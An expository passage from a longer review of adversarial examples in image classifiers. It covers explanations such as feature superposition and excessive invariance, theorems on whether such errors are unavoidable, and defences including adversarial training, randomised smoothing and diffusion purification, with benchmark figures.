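A network can also misclassify an image because it fails to respond to a change that people find decisive. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They used a network that they could run backwards to recover an image from its final numbers. Some of those numbers are the class scores, and the rest describe everything else about the image. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. If the scores come from a dog and the rest from a ship, the result looks like the ship, but the network gives it exactly the dog's scores.

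Tramèr and colleagues exploited the same weakness with digits they altered by hand, keeping each change within a norm bound. The changes altered the label people gave but usually not the network's. A network trained to give the same label after any change up to a certain size will do so even when the change alters the class.

In their 2023 study *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues altered noise until a chosen layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph. They called the resulting images model metamers, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people. When the researchers matched a later layer, the network still gave the image the photograph's class, but people usually could not recognise it. Other networks often failed to recognise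 it too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. People recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack. He looks for an image x' at least a distance ε from the original x that the network still classifies correctly:

‖x' − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x') = y

The program changes the image to lower the loss for the correct class. Whenever a step brings the image closer than ε to the original, the program moves it back out to that distance. At an ε of 16, the change to a CIFAR-10 image is as large overall as shifting every colour value by about 74 brightness levels, and the image looks like coloured noise. The network's accuracy stays at 100% because of how Borji made and selected the images.

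Most of the evidence on whether people can still recognise the images is indirect. Borji used other networks as stand-ins for a large group of people, so the results don't show what a person would see. A separately trained CIFAR-10 network recognised 48.5% of the images at an ε of 16, and CLIP recognised 24%.

He also ran a pilot with five people, who gave 260 usable answers in all.

| ε | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
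|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People answering "cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| Number of answers | 40 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 12 |

The 8% in the last column is one answer out of 12, but the fall from 88% is too steep to be due to chance. The "cannot tell" answers show that people did not see some other animal. The images at large ε are therefore closer to fooling images than to a confusing distribution.

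Random noise of the same size made images about as hard for the five people to recognise as the computed changes did, so the pilot does not show that those changes are especially damaging to human recognition. Borji also found that his changes destroyed texture long before they destroyed edges. If texture bias explained why people and the network disagree, a network that relies more on shape should have been better at recognising the images from their remaining edges. Borji expected this of a small transformer, but it did worse than a second convolutional network.

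### Many features in the same numbers

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with d numbers can represent at most d features without overlap, because at most d directions can be at right angles to one another. Networks seem to represent many more features by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers.

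Suppose feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i. When the network reads feature j, it gets

a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_i · v_j)

The sum is the interference from the other features. An ordinary image activates only a few of them, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many and choose the signs so that their contributions add up. If 400 features each overlap feature j by 0.05 and are each activated by 0.1, the interference with aligned signs is 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2. With random signs it would typically be about 0.1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied to features instead of pixels.

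Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. This would explain why perturbations look like noise, since they activate many features whose only relation to the target class is a shared direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an estimate of features per dimension has a correlation of about 0.99 with adversarial vulnerability and falls with adversarial training. But adversarial training also changes many other things about a network, so the correlation cannot establish the cause.

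The relabelling experiment is harder to explain by superposition. If a perturbation only exploited accidental overlaps between features in one network, a different network should learn nothing from it about real frogs. Superposition could still explain the result if networks trained on the same data pack their features in similar ways. Nakkiran's perturbations are easier to explain by accidental overlaps, because they mislead one network and other networks learn nothing from them.

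### Which explanations apply to unaltered photographs

| Explanation | Prediction for unaltered photographs |
|---|---|
| Small changes to many pixels add up | No particular errors |
| Overlapping features interfere | Few errors, because ordinary images activate few features at once |
| Faint patterns predict the class | Scattered errors, where the faint patterns in a picture happen to suit another class |
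| Networks ignore some decisive changes | Errors on classes that differ mainly in something the network ignores |
| Networks rely on texture, colour or background | Repeated errors towards a class that one can name in advance |

Faint patterns are unlikely to produce a confusing distribution as long as the photographs resemble the training set, because a useful feature, by definition, points to the right class on average. For a network to mistake dogs for frogs this way, natural photographs of dogs would have to repeatedly contain the faint patterns of frogs. The average could shift if every photograph came from an unfamiliar camera or was compressed in an unusual way, since either can alter fine detail throughout an image, but the shift would not necessarily favour one wrong class.

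People and networks may also disagree because networks ignore some changes that determine the class for people, but all the experiments on this used computed or edited images. To find photographs with the same effect, a researcher would have to know which differences a network ignores and then find two real classes that those differences distinguish.

A photographer could also exploit networks' reliance on texture. People would call a sofa covered in leopard print a sofa, but a network that relies on texture should tend to classify it as a leopard. Tinted light or an unusual background would allow similar tests. The photographer would have to check how often the network classifies the sofa as a leopard and how often it gives some other wrong label. The results of Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that networks trained on billions of images would mistake the sofa for a leopard less often than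 the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2018.

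## Whether misclassified images are mathematically unavoidable

A network learns to rely on texture, backgrounds and faint patterns during training, so better training might remove the errors this causes. Several groups have argued that some errors would still remain because of geometry. They reason that in a space with very many dimensions, if a classifier gets some inputs wrong, almost every input is close to one of them.

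### Why almost every image lies close to a large set

In an image of pure static, each of the 150,528 values is a random number between 0 and 1. Such images can be sorted into two classes, dark if the average value is below one half and light otherwise. The high and low values mostly cancel out, so the average is almost always within about 0.002 of one half, and lowering every value very slightly turns a light image dark. For more than 99.9% of light images, this change has an ℓ2 length below 1, whereas two random images of static are typically about 158 apart.

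Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. When it holds, nearly all points lie a short distance from any set with a fair share of the probability, whatever the set's shape. For points spread evenly over a sphere, theorems called isoperimetric inequalities show that a cap, the piece a flat cut slices off, has the fewest points close to it of all sets of the same size, including scattered ones.

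Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, set out the general argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The inputs come from a concentrated distribution, in which any set with 1% of the probability lies close to 99% of the inputs.
2. The classifier misclassifies at least 1% of the inputs.
3. Therefore, 99% of the inputs lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

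To put this in symbols, let E be the set of errors, μ(E) its probability, and E_ε the set of all inputs within ε of E. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest value that μ(E_ε) can take for any set with μ(E) ≥ α. Then

share of inputs with an error within ε ≥ h(error rate, ε)

The argument does not depend on how the classifier works. The first premise is the doubtful one, because it assumes something about the inputs that may not be true of photographs. The nearby misclassified input may also belong to a different class from the starting input. For example, the misclassified image nearest to a picture of a cat might be a picture of a dog that the network mistakes for a cat.

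### Two spheres, one inside the other

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a case simple enough to calculate. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, with one class at distance 1 from the centre and the other at distance 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones.

They then used gradients to search for errors, keeping each point on its own sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Each error was an ordinary member of its class that random sampling could have produced.

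Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on this distance. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. With an error rate of one in ten million, it is about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the distance.

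In 60 trained networks of three designs, the measured distances came close to this limit. The errors were about as far away as the error rates permitted, so explaining them did not require a peculiar flaw in the networks.

Adversarial examples are still avoidable in this problem. A classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose design suits the problem, on unlimited data, and it learned a perfect boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution, based on the distances between points. Two points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere 1.84, so joining every pair closer than about 1.5 links the inner points together and leaves the outer ones isolated. Small perturbations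 do not change that pattern.

### A flat boundary in Gaussian noise

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, but the distribution of random noise is known exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues therefore studied noisy copies of one photograph at a time in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). They assumed that the noise does not change the correct class.

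Suppose a network classifies the clean photograph correctly but gets 1% of its noisy copies wrong, where the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 at every value. Suppose also that the region of errors has a flat boundary at distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d, so

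μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. With 150,528 inputs, the noise has a typical length of σ√n = 0.1 × 388, or about 39, so a typical noisy copy is about 167 times farther away than the nearest error. A perturbation of length 0.23 could change about 3,500 of the values by one brightness level each and leave the rest unchanged.

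Ford and colleagues compared this formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance they found was close to the prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle when σ was 0.08. At that error rate, a flat boundary would be 0.246 away, and an attack found a "poodle" error at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur. The error rate for one wrong class therefore doesn't limit how close an error of another class can be.

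Without the flat boundary, the theorem is weaker. If the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever shape the error region has. But the starting point is now a noisy copy, not the clean photograph. Suppose the network fails only on the 1% of copies with the longest noise. A typical noisy copy is then within about 0.2 of an error, while the clean photograph is about 39 away from one. (Randomised smoothing, a defence against small perturbations, relies on the same Gaussian geometry.)

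### Perturbed errors do not imply ordinary ones

Under these assumptions, errors on unmodified inputs imply errors nearby, but the reverse does not follow. On the two spheres, a classifier with its boundary at radius 1.01 instead of 1.15 classifies every point correctly. Yet moving any point on the inner sphere outwards by slightly more than 0.01 changes its classification, so every inner point has an adversarial example.

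Even when perturbed errors are possible inputs, they may be too rare to matter. Gilmer and colleagues trained their simpler network on only a million points, and it misplaced its boundary along more than 300 of the 500 directions. They estimate that it would still misclassify at most one random point in a hundred billion. A gradient search can find such an error, but random sampling almost never would.

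In practice, too, reducing one kind of error does not always reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training usually made networks better at handling noise as well. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was an exception. It resisted small perturbations better but handled noise no better.

### Classes that fill too much of the space

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) apply concentration to the classes themselves. If a classifier gives a class at most half of the space, the other classes fill at least half. By concentration, that other half lies close to nearly everything, including nearly all points of the first class. For images with values between 0 and 1 and the ℓ2 norm, the share of a class that the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after a change of length ε is at least

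1 − U·exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the class is packed. It is the highest density of the class divided by the density of pure static. If a class is spread out as evenly as static, U is 1, and an ε of 1 is enough to affect at least 99.97% of the class.

Photographs are packed far more tightly than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Even if the images in a class were only restricted to one half of the range for each of their 150,528 values, U would be 2^150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129. That is roughly the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, so an attacker allowed to change that much could swap in another photograph.

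More pixels do not necessarily make a classifier easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues prove that making every MNIST digit b times as wide, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, also makes the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier b times as long. The variety of the images seems to matter more. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have almost the same number of values as CIFAR-10 pictures, but networks were much easier to fool on CIFAR-10.

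Shafahi and colleagues think the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how perturbations are measured. With the max norm, for example, their guarantee that adversarial examples exist is usually too weak to be useful for images.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) groups this work with theorems that start from ordinary test errors, although this work's proof uses no error rate. It contrasts them with bounds that compare the distributions of the two classes and hold even for classifiers with no ordinary errors. If many images in one class lie within 2ε of images in the other, an attacker who can move each image by up to ε can bring both images in such a pair to the same point, where a classifier must give them the same label and so get at least one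 wrong.

### A theorem about every possible image

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about photographs by counting every possible grid of pixels. They take any class that contains at most half of these grids. For images of n by n pixels with h colour channels, all but a share r of the class can leave it after a change to at most

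2 + n·√( (h/2)·ln(2/r) )

of the values. At 224 by 224 pixels in colour, with r at 1%, this comes to about 634 values out of 150,528, or 0.4%.

That is a small fraction, but each value may change across its entire range. The allowance is enough to change all three values in 211 pixels, which could form a line almost all the way across the picture that anyone would see. The ℓ2 version of the theorem gives a length of about 6.3. This could be a change of about four brightness levels everywhere, too faint to notice, or a full change to about 13 pixels, and the theorem does not determine which.

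As an example, Dai and Gifford lay a line drawing of a parachute over a photograph and over static. The drawing is a small change by their measure, but people clearly see a parachute in both pictures, so a network that answered "parachute" would be right.

They also apply the theorem to people. They imagine a person who looks at images on a monitor and gives each one a label or no label, with a record to keep repeated answers consistent. At least half of all possible images would probably get no label, since nearly all of them look like static. If so, the labelled images meet the theorem's condition, and more than 99% of them must lie within the same small distance of an image the person would leave unlabelled.

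The 99% figure seems to contradict experience because every possible image counts equally toward it. A clear photograph of a panda has a vast number of noisy versions, and the great majority have about as much noise as a person can see through. A typical image in the class "panda" is therefore so noisy that the panda is barely recognizable. The theorem's conclusion could hold for all such images without holding for any clear photograph. Dai and Gifford likewise attribute their result to the fact that most of a set lies near its boundary in high dimensions. Their machine-learning conference version has a more cautious title, *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, and claims only that most images in a class can be moved outside it.

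Sorting images into a fixed list of classes creates boundaries, and some images lie right beside them. This is a weaker claim and needs hardly any mathematics. Turnbull and Čevora (2023) make it in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* and add that people have borderline cases too, such as pictures that could show a dog or a muffin. They also argue that the share of images that are unstable approaches zero as resolution rises, because a ball of fixed radius takes up less and less of the space. The light and dark images are a counterexample. At any high resolution, about 92% of images of static lie within 0.5 of the boundary between light and dark, because the boundary is large enough to pass close to most of them.

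### Whether photographs fit the assumptions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because the theorems based on concentration of measure may not apply to it.

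Two classes might occupy the same small region, so a small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues also require the classes' regions to be more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. A classifier can then be made robust by assigning each region, and everything within ε of it, to its class. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one.

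Their main reason for thinking photographs are like this is that people classify them well despite small perturbations. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) also cites people as evidence against the hypothesis that no robust classifier exists. That evidence is good but incomplete, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's answer. The perturbations in the human experiments came from networks, and a white-box attack on human vision, if one were possible, might fool people with much smaller changes.

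Measurements on image collections do not rely on human performance. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for a set of errors with as few images close to it as possible. For CIFAR-10, with each value allowed to change by 8/255, they found a set that leaves more than 93% of images safe, while an earlier method had estimated about 82%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that the best networks barely exceeded 70%, a gap of more than 20 points that concentration cannot explain.

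Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, but they could construct an error set containing 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59.

These sets are not the errors of any trained network, and finding one doesn't show that a network could learn to make errors only within that set. The search also ignored the labels, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that estimating the true limit requires them. Still, that paper agrees that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of existing classifiers.

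Some of the theorems do not apply to a classifier that may abstain. Shafahi and colleagues assume that every point gets a class, so the classes have to fill the whole space, including images of pure static. If a classifier gives no class to most of that space, the regions it does label can be small and far apart. An attacker could still push a photograph into the unlabelled space, but the classifier would give no answer instead of a wrong one. How well this works depends on the rule for abstaining.

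### Distance to an error and confusing distributions

Nearly all these theorems concern distance. The table shows what each one assumes about errors on unmodified inputs.

| Result | Errors on unmodified inputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues, spheres | Assumed | An error lies near the average point |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Assumed | An error lies near almost every input, if the inputs are concentrated |
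| Ford and colleagues | Assumed for noisy copies | An error lies near a typical noisy copy |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Not needed | Another class lies near almost every member of a spread-out class |
| Dai and Gifford | Not needed | Almost every possible image in a class lies near its edge |
| Pal and colleagues | Not needed | A robust classifier exists if the classes are small and well separated |

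Some of the theorems assume that the network makes ordinary errors. That assumption alone guarantees the weak version of a confusing distribution, because one can select the misclassified images. The theorems do not show whether the network assigns all of these images to one class, or whether a photographer could follow a description of them.

No theorem about all classifiers could prove that confusing distributions are unavoidable. Such a distribution requires a classifier to disagree with people, but the person in Dai and Gifford's room is also a classifier and never disagrees with their own labels. A proof would therefore have to use some fact about how networks learn, such as their limited data or computing time. The distance theorems can cover people because they require only that the label changes, not that it becomes wrong.

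Isoperimetry suggests where a robust classifier's errors might lie. In Gaussian noise, an error set of a given probability is furthest from typical points when it consists of everything beyond a single flat boundary. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues placed their distant error set along the direction in which the digits vary most. A network that became as robust as possible without making fewer errors might therefore gather its errors in one describable region, which would be closer to a confusing distribution than scattered errors are. Trained networks may never come close to having such an ideal error set.

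*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* summarises an argument by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues that applies to generated images with no added noise. If the random numbers fed to the generator are normally distributed, the geometry of Gaussian noise also applies to them. A vector of 128 such numbers typically has a length of about 11. If a classifier divides the generator's images equally between two classes, moving the vector a distance of 0.67 is enough to move at least half of each class into the other. The result is another image from the same generator, but it may really show the other class, so this argument doesn't establish an error either.

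More direct evidence comes from an unintended effect of JPEG compression. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network that had been trained to cope with noise. It correctly classified 57% of heavily noisy ImageNet photographs, but only 10% of the published versions, which had been compressed as JPEGs. In one pair that looks almost the same to a person, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" at 99% to "submarine" at 52%. Nobody had computed these changes to fool the network, and anyone can add the same amount of noise to an image and save it as a JPEG. However, the accuracy figures do not show whether the errors for each class were mostly to one wrong class.

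## Defences against small perturbations

Concentration of measure explains only a small part of why small changes so easily cause networks to misclassify images, so better training should help. The most successful method so far is adversarial training. Other defences classify many noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer, or try to remove the perturbation before classification. Many more seemed just as good when first published but proved weaker when other researchers tested them harder.

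### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss when an attacker may make the worst permitted change to every image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. A program alternates between them, one batch of images at a time:

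1. It gives every image in the batch a random perturbation within the bound.
2. Holding the weights fixed, it strengthens each perturbation with several steps of projected gradient descent.
3. It pairs each perturbed image with the original image's label.
4. Holding the perturbations fixed, it moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It discards the perturbations and starts again with the next batch, because the new weights have different weak points.

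Step 2 finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so the program trains the network against a somewhat weaker attacker than the formula describes. Step 3 relies on the copied label, so if a perturbation has changed what the picture shows, the network learns a wrong answer.

The attack also adds a lot of computation to training. Ten attack steps per image are common on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that each round of training then takes nine times as much computation. Larger datasets require compromises, such as using fewer steps. The four ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make their images had trained with only three.

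Many recipes use a variant named TRADES, which splits the loss into two parts:

loss on x + β · (difference between the network's outputs for x and x + δ)

The first part rewards the correct answer on the unaltered image. The second rewards giving the same answer on nearby images, without using the label, so that answer can be wrong. A larger β increases stability but reduces accuracy.

### Defences that hid the gradient

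*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

A defence can hide the gradient unintentionally. Rounding pixel values turns a smooth function into a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random changes to the image change the gradient's direction each time, and a very long chain of calculations can shrink the gradient to almost zero. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but the misclassified images are still as close to the original image as before. Attackers can find them by replacing the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, by averaging over the randomness, or by searching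 without gradients.

A defence's measured robustness may be overstated if an attack does better with less information. The public ranking RobustBench lists a 2020 defence that had 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard test. More restarts, nearly all using a gradient-free attack, lowered this to 7.40%.

Researchers learned to test their defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for one particular defence, but these tests helped less than they had hoped. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted such tests.

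*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a network that takes in several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions, makes predictions at several of its layers, and combines them so that no single prediction can decide the answer. They reported a robust accuracy of about 48% on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%. Perturbations computed against the network also looked to people like the target class, which seemed a sign of genuine robustness.

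Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues tested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions hid the gradient. An adaptive attack lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 below 15%. Perturbations that make sense to people are therefore not enough to show that a network is robust.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

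Adaptive attacks take expert work and differ from one defence to the next, so defences are hard to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced a standard test, AutoAttack, in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a response to a 2019 checklist that asked researchers to use varied attacks and check that each had run long enough to converge.

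AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the nearest class boundary, and one uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and none of the four attacks succeeds. The result is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, since a fifth attack might break more images. AutoAttack is still a harder test than a long run of one method. The ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues tested kept 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

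*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defences by this test. To keep out defences that only hide the gradient, it accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when they classify an image and do not run an optimisation loop to reach an answer. It also lists the result of any stronger attack that somebody finds.

The table gives some CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, for an ε of 8/255. MeanSparse is a 2024 method that suppresses small variations inside an already trained network.

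| Network | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

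MeanSparse appeared to add one or two points of robust accuracy. Under an attack that replaced its operation with a smooth approximation, the whole gain disappeared and both networks scored slightly lower than without it. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. AutoAttack can overestimate a defence by a few points even when the defence complies with the rules.

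Four published defences lower in the ranking have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, though they classify about 90% of unaltered images correctly.

### ImageNet figures

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading ImageNet entry, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse added, has an ordinary accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at an ε of 4/255. The robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack might lower it, as it did on the smaller images.

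The Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested without MeanSparse reached 79.7% and 62.3%. Both figures come from a random sample of 1,000 photographs, so the second is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The two networks' results do not establish which is more robust.

Training on more data has produced higher robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0%, 11.4 points above the earlier record, for a transformer with about a billion weights, adversarially trained on about a billion images from the web. The top network on RobustBench, the ranking that Bunzel used, had a lower figure, so the ranking understates what adversarial training has achieved on ImageNet.

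### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same design, or of a similar design if nobody had published a figure for the same one. The adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the gap was only 3.5 points for networks trained against a weaker attack, whose perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5.

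For several ImageNet designs, the comparison uses networks trained with the original recipe, although better recipes now exist. The recent robust networks were trained with modern recipes, so adversarial training may reduce performance by more than these averages.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave a simple example of why making a classifier robust to small perturbations might reduce its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. For illustration, suppose that each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals y 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but the average of all 10,000 is 0.03y plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of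 the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change that average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and it then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that has to withstand the attack must therefore rely on the strong feature, which lowers its accuracy to 95%. The weak features correspond to the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. The example does not prove that image classifiers face the same trade-off, since photographs may contain enough strong features for a network to be both accurate and robust if it learns to use them.

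### Randomised smoothing

Testing can show that a defence fails, but not that it will withstand the next attack. Randomised smoothing has a proven guarantee, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave in exact form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of an image x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs an ordinary network f on all of them. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often.

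Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the leading class A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up B. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change g's answer.

The proof uses the geometry of Gaussian noise. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. A's share of the copies falls fastest if the region that f assigns to A ends at a flat boundary, straight across the direction of movement. In that worst case, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by d/σ. By the same reasoning, Φ⁻¹(p_B) can rise by at most d/σ. A stays in the lead as long as

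Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ

and solving this for d gives the formula for R.

For example, let σ be 0.5, p_A 0.99 and p_B 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. At a distance of 0.5, the network would still classify at least 90.8% of the noisy copies as A. At 1.16 the worst case is a tie between A and B, and the proof does not cover larger distances.

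The guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than R, including those from attacks not yet invented. But it applies only to the vote, g, so a single run of f is as easy to mislead as before. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if f assigns all 100,000 copies to A, the radius is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

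A radius of 1.16 is also small for a large photograph. It allows a change of about three quarters of one brightness level in each of 150,528 values. The usual ImageNet test allows a change of four levels in each value, which can add up to an ℓ2 norm of 6.1, well outside the certified radius. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the same radius allows about five levels per value. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p_A. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5.

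Other methods prove robustness by tracking how each layer can change a perturbation. One such network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two, a much narrower range than anyone has established for the leading entry. The trade-off is that it classifies only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly.

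### Purification by a diffusion model

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, which is left unchanged. The best-known version, DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022), uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary images. It adds enough random noise to the suspect image to mask a faint perturbation but leave the main shapes visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise, filling in fine detail typical of its training images. Part of the perturbation survives if too little noise is added, but too much noise may cause the model to generate a different object.

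DiffPure removed most of the effect of projected gradient descent in the NatADiff experiments, but that attack did not account for the purifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier can target it and the classifier together. Their combined gradient is hard to compute because it passes through many random denoising steps, and early tests relied on approximations. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim calculated the gradient more accurately and found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 20 percentage points lower than originally claimed. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists calculating gradients through purifiers, one segment at a time, among the established methods of attacking images.

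Purification and smoothing both use randomness when they classify an image, so the RobustBench rules exclude them unless they come with a proof of robustness. Smoothing has such a proof, but DiffPure's good results come from tests whose outcomes depend on how well the attacker handles the randomness.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. The collection has only 50,000 training images, so they used generative models to make up to 100 million more. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on synthetic images of varying quality and fitted formulas to the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of the formulas reduces to

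L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

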